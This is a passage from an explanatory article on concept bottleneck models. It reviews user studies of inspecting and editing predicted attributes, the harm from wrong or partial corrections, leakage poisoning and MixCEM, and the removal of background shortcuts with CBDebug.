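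The largest weights can match even if the attributes contribute little to the decision. An attribute score can't exceed 1, but the unnamed units have no such limit, so a unit with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 50 contributes 5 points. Many small contributions can also add up. If five attributes contribute 1 point each and 500 unnamed units contribute 0.02 each, the attributes contribute 5 points in total and the unnamed units 10. The hybrid's label predictor is linear, so its developer could publish these sums for each photograph. They would show how much the attributes contribute better than a list of the largest weights does.

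He accepts that a person can't fully reconstruct the reasoning of a model that uses outside information, but he sees this as a limit of any model with an incomplete attribute list, because even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. He confuses explaining the species with explaining the model's decision. If the decisive attribute is missing, the independent model's 22 scores can't explain why a bird belongs to its species, but together with the weights they fully account for the model's answer, even when it is wrong.

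Espinosa Zarlenga struggles to see a reason to prefer the less accurate model. His case is strong for someone who mainly wants correct answers and the ability to improve them, but someone who must approve the stated reasons has a reason to prefer it. When two species share all 22 attributes, the independent model gives them nearly equal totals, so the reviewer can see that the attributes don't distinguish them. The hybrid may choose one with high confidence, and the reviewer can't tell whether it used the bird's legs or the branch behind them.

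## What people achieve by inspecting and correcting attributes

Researchers have rarely tested whether displaying attributes helps people decide when to accept a prediction and when to overrule it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, reviewed earlier studies and found that most tested whether people found explanations clear, or whether explanations helped them predict a model's output. Only two measured how well a person and a model performed together.

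Das and colleagues (2023) had people play game-like tasks alone, then with explanations, then alone again, so the study measured what the explanations taught them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, 2025), people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten photographs, each showing either a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). Lay participants played 15 games of Blackjack, all but the first with suggestions from a model. Depending on their group, participants saw attribute scores, heat maps and a slider for changing each score.

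According to Bogani and colleagues, the Blackjack results gave some evidence that editing attributes helps, mainly when the model is less accurate. But each group had only 13 people, and sliders are a confusing way to set attributes that are either true or false. The dermatology study had no group that worked unaided or saw only the predicted diagnosis, so it can't show how much the attributes contributed.

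### Two sparrows and four levels of help

Bogani and colleagues recruited 705 people online for two larger studies. In one, 342 people classified photographs from CUB as either Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. The first had no help, the second saw the model's predicted species, and the third also saw which of six attributes, such as "striped chest" and "white throat", the model had detected. The fourth saw all of this and could also change the attributes and see the new prediction. The researchers kept the list short partly because work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in 2023 suggested that people may find models with many attributes impractical.

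Each participant classified ten photographs and got no feedback. The model was right on eight of the ten, so anyone who always accepted its answer would score 80%. In the other study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, under the same four conditions.

| Help from the model | Sparrows: all photographs | Sparrows: model right | Emails: all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | 76% |
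| Predicted class | 79% | 85% | 81% |
| Class and attributes | 82% | 90% | 83% |
| Class and editable attributes | 83% | 89% | 83% |

On sparrows, both groups that saw attributes did significantly better than the group without help. The group that saw only the predicted species did not, but the differences among the three groups with help were not significant. The study therefore provides good evidence that a model with attributes helps people, but much weaker evidence that the attributes themselves do. Always accepting the model's answer would have scored only about three points below the best group.

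Attributes should be most useful when the model is wrong. The published averages imply that, on photographs the model misclassified, people were right roughly 70% of the time without help, 55% when they saw only the predicted species, 50% when they saw fixed attributes, and 60% when they could edit the attributes. None of these differences was significant, and the model got only four photographs in the set wrong. Still, the results give no sign that seeing the attributes protected people from the model's mistakes.

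### The people who used the controls

Participants who could edit attributes changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, so they could recognise some errors. They classified 88% of photographs correctly when they had changed an attribute, and 79% when they had not.

However, 30 of the 86 people in this group (35%) never changed an attribute. Without them, the group's accuracy rises to 86%, compared with 79% for people who saw only the species. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.049, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

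This comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. People who edit attributes may also look more carefully at birds, and the researchers could not remove equally passive people from the other groups. The averages suggest that this matters. If the whole group scored 83% and the editors 86%, the 30 others must have scored about 77%, while the fixed-attribute group, who used the display in the same way, averaged 82%. With so few people the gap could be chance, but we would expect it if the less careful participants never edited.

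Bogani and colleagues acknowledge self-selection but doubt that it explains everything, because the same exclusion made no difference in the email study. That is a weak check, because extra care may help people more with unfamiliar sparrows than with emails, whether or not they edit anything.

They also attribute the improvement mainly to photographs that the model got wrong, where accuracy rose from 60% to 65%. But those were a fifth of the photographs, so they added about 1 percentage point to overall accuracy. The other four fifths, where accuracy rose from 89% to 91%, added about 1.6 points. The editors' advantage therefore came at least as much from agreeing with the model when it was right as from overruling it when it was wrong.

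### Emails and fuzzy attributes

The email model used attributes such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", which are harder to judge than the colour of a throat. People were more accurate with each of the three kinds of help than alone, and again the three did not differ significantly. People were worse at finding errors in this task, changing 22% of the wrong attributes and 9% of the right ones. Editing brought no benefit, as accuracy was 82% on emails where people changed something and 83% where they did not. In the group, 36% of people never edited.

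Fixed attributes did help when the model misclassified an email. People who saw them were right 68% of the time in these cases, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. The sparrow study did not find this benefit.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that attributes help most when the task feels difficult, the attributes are easy to identify and people actively edit them. These are reasonable conditions to aim for, but the two studies can't separate their effects. Sparrows differ from emails in both familiarity and the clarity of their attributes, and a study of photographs differs from a study of text in many other ways.

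### Photographs chosen for the test

The sparrow study used 20 photographs that clearly showed all six attributes, and the researchers checked the attribute labels by hand. This was a sensible way to test the display without confusing participants with bad labels. It also removed the problems that make CUB's attributes hard to trust.

In ordinary use, a photograph may show a sparrow from behind. A person who sees no stripes might switch off "striped chest", which would be accurate for the photograph. But a label predictor trained on species labels would then shift its prediction toward species without striped chests. The display would need a third option, "not visible", and the label predictor would need to be able to use it.

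The test was also much smaller than the usual task. A person can check six attributes in a few seconds, but the standard CUB models have 112 attributes and 200 species. The participants were probably more attentive than most users, because the researchers excluded the 38% of recruits for the sparrow study who failed an attention check or repeatedly left the browser tab.

### Better decisions and knowledge of the model

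People's accuracy could clearly improve even if they didn't understand why the model chose a species. The words "striped chest" can teach someone who has never compared sparrows to look at the chest. This tip would help just as much if the model had identified the bird from its head. To separate the benefit of such tips from that of understanding the model, a study could give one group the six attribute names as a checklist, without the model's scores.

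Bogani and colleagues measured accuracy, confidence and trust. They did not test understanding directly by having people predict the model's answer after one attribute changes. Their display did give people a chance to learn this, because they could edit an attribute and see the result. The model also had a linear label predictor and no side channel, so the result followed from the attributes on the screen. A concept embedding model with the same display could improve decisions just as much, even though its answers would depend on numbers the display didn't show.

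The trust ratings show how knowledge of one part of a model can mislead people about another. Participants who edited attributes were less inclined than those who saw only the species to agree that the system could do the task better than a novice. The model did outperform people working without help in this test, identifying 80% of the photographs correctly compared with their 73%. Participants who edited attributes may have noticed errors in them and inferred too much about the accuracy of the species predictions. They received no feedback that would have corrected this impression.

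### Corrections that are wrong

Most experiments on interventions assume that the person is always right. Skirzyński and colleagues dropped this assumption in their robot benchmark, comparing true corrections with those from a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every attribute and from a language model that is right about 80% of the time overall. The table shows results for an ordinary concept bottleneck model with a complete attribute list. The model classified 84.5% of robots correctly before any corrections.

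| Attributes corrected per robot | True values | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

Accuracy was highest when the expert answered about only one attribute, chosen because it was likely to change the predicted class. Further answers reduced accuracy, probably because the model's scores for the remaining attributes were often more reliable than the expert's answers. A correction improves a score on average only if the person is right more often than the model, so asking people to review every attribute can be worse than asking about one.

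The language model's answers were almost useless, even though they were as accurate overall as the expert's. Most of its mistakes were about whether the robot had knees, the attribute that most often needed correcting because the detector could only guess it. When the team swapped only the answers about knees, the language model's answers became useful and the expert's became almost useless. A reviewer's average accuracy therefore matters less than their accuracy on the attributes that the detector gets wrong.

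Correcting attributes does not fix every error, and it can make accuracy worse. When the list lacked an attribute for pointy feet, the ordinary model correctly classified only 77% of robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92% of other robots, even after someone had corrected every listed attribute. In a model with machine-labelled attributes, replacing all the attribute scores with the benchmark's reference values lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6% because the label predictor had relied on leakage.

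### Correcting only some of the errors

A true correction can also do harm when other scores are still wrong. In the earlier four-attribute model of the two blue birds, the grosbeak's lead over the bunting is

5 × (wing-bar score) + 2 × (face-mask score) − 2.

Correcting one attribute can make a prediction worse if the model's errors were cancelling out. Suppose a photograph shows a grosbeak with visible wing bars and no visible mask. The model scores the bars at 0.2 and the mask at 0.8, both badly wrong, but the errors cancel and "grosbeak" still leads "indigo bunting" by 0.6. If a birdwatcher corrects only the mask, to 0, "grosbeak" falls behind by 1 and the model predicts "indigo bunting". If she also corrects the bars to 1, "grosbeak" leads by 3 and the prediction is right again.

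Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study when this happens on average and not just in unlucky photographs. They define the harm of correcting a set of attributes S as

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅),

where R(S) is the average error in the class after the corrections and R(∅) is the error without any. The error here is the training loss, which also counts how confident the model was. A positive value means that true corrections made the model worse.

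Side channels make such harm more likely because they can learn to compensate for errors in the attributes. Suppose a model often misses joint space narrowing in a certain kind of knee X-ray, and its side channel has learned to add one grade of arthritis to make up for it. The attributes contribute 1, the side channel adds 1, and the model correctly predicts grade 2. When a radiologist corrects the missed attribute, the attributes contribute 2, but the side channel still adds 1, so the model wrongly predicts grade 3.

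This result bears on the case for extra information in the previous section. Espinosa Zarlenga, an author of the new work, had earlier proposed two conditions under which leakage should be benign. The new work proves that they are not enough. For any tolerance ε and any amount of harm M, some example meets the localisation condition exactly and misses the sufficiency condition by less than ε, yet corrections raise its average squared error by more than M. Because the proof uses an artificial example, it shows that the conditions give no guarantee, but not how often real models fail.

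Using real photographs, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 CUB attributes and simulated corrections in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, which trains a model to do well once every attribute is correct, correcting all 50 attributes reduced the average error slightly. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error rose above its starting value at some point along the way, so people who stop early could end up with a higher error than they started with.

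The team's remedy adds a penalty whenever correcting one more attribute raises the error:

penalty = max(0, error after the correction − error before it).

During training, the method applies this to randomly chosen steps in random orders. It adjusts only the side channel and the label predictor, leaving the attribute scores unchanged. The share of harmful orders fell from 91.2% to 51.4%, and species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

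The harm was smaller than these percentages suggest, because an order counts as harmful if the average error rises at all. The largest rise averaged only 0.0054 before the remedy and 0.0004 after it. The study doesn't report how many predicted species changed for the worse. Its corrections came from CUB's labels for individual photographs, in which workers made many mistakes, so some of the corrected values were wrong. The harm was greater when the 50 attributes left more of the species information unexplained, which suggests that an incomplete list makes partial corrections riskier.

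### Corrections on unfamiliar images

People are most likely to correct a model's attributes when an image is unlike those the model was trained on, such as a noisy X-ray that a radiologist can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* by adding random specks to test images and then correcting the attributes.

Once someone has corrected every attribute in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the label predictor receives the same numbers for a noisy image as for a clean one, because each correction replaces a score with a fixed value. A concept embedding model still uses vectors computed from the image after a correction, and noise distorts those vectors. Even with every attribute corrected, this model was much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. The study calls this *leakage poisoning* and found similar problems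 in other designs with side channels.

It also proposes a useful minimum standard, which is that after someone corrects some attributes, a model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that receives only those corrected values. If a model does worse, its use of the image has made the corrections less useful.

The proposed model, MixCEM, splits each attribute vector into a fixed part, shared by all images, and a part that depends on the image:

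vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × image part.

Here p is the attribute score and H(p) is its entropy in bits. A score of 0.5 has an entropy of 1, which removes the image part completely. At 0.9 the image part keeps 53% of its strength, and at 0.99 it keeps 92%. A model tends to be less certain about unfamiliar images, so this weighting is meant to make it rely more on the fixed part, which noise can't affect. The method also drops image parts at random during training so that the label predictor learns to work without them.

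MixCEM usually met the minimum standard on noisy images, and it responded to corrections far better than the other designs with side channels. It did not make the models robust before correction, however. On CUB, with a quarter of the usual attributes, corrupting 5% of the pixels lowered its accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7%, while the concept embedding model's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 24.1%. The design also depends on the model detecting unusual images. If a strange background produces a confident score of 0.99, nearly all of the image part remains. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues add that corrections can't help when the image is too poor for the expert to recognise the attribute either.

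### Finding and removing a shortcut

Correcting an attribute fixes one prediction but does not stop the model from making the same mistake on other photographs. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tested whether people can find an attribute that the model should never use and remove it permanently.

Six graduate students in computer science reviewed two kinds of model. One used parts of training images as its attributes, somewhat like ProtoPNet, and the other was a post-hoc concept bottleneck model with text attributes. The models distinguished water birds from land birds, or cats from dogs. In the training pictures, water birds mostly appeared on water, and the setting tended to differ between cats and dogs. The students marked every attribute they considered a shortcut, such as "beach" or "forest".

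Two students who reviewed the same model agreed much more closely on image parts (97.9% on birds and 82.4% on pets) than on text attributes (51.4% and 44.8%). They had two advantages that people looking for an unknown fault in a working system would not have, because the instructions warned them about shortcuts and the researchers had deliberately put suspicious words on the text list.

The next table gives each model's accuracy on the group of pictures where it did worst, such as water birds on land. A model that relies on the background fails there even if its average accuracy is high.

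| Model | Original | Marked attributes removed | Removed, then retrained | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, image parts | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Birds, text | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Cats and dogs, image parts | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Cats and dogs, text | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removing the marked attributes slightly improved the models that used image parts but made those that used text attributes worse. The text models used only about 10 to 30 attributes and had relied heavily on the background, so the removal left them little useful evidence. After ordinary retraining, models often learned the same shortcut through different attributes. When the students had removed words such as "harbor" and "lake", one model learned to use "water" instead, and it replaced "forest" and "tree" with "bamboo".

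CBDebug, the method that Enouen and Galhotra propose, uses the marked attributes to change the training data. It first scores every training picture for them. It then trains a small classifier to distinguish the real combinations of shortcut scores and classes from randomly shuffled ones. If that classifier gives a combination the probability η of being shuffled, the picture gets the weight

u = η / (1 − η).

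A water bird on water is typical of the real data, so η might be 0.2 and the weight 0.25. A water bird in a forest looks more like a shuffled pair, so η might be 0.8 and the weight 4. The model therefore learns more from pictures where the shortcut fails. The method also mixes pieces of the unwanted backgrounds into typical pictures without changing their labels.

CBDebug had the highest worst-group accuracy in the table in all four cases, so the students' judgements contained useful information. But the text model for birds reached only 51.9%, about chance for two classes, and its results varied widely between sessions. It relied less on the background than before, but still didn't reliably recognise the birds in the worst group.

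The students who reviewed text attributes also saw only the attributes' names. They could reject "beach" because it describes a background, but they had no reason to reject "hooked seabird beak", even if the model computed that score from the sea behind the bird.
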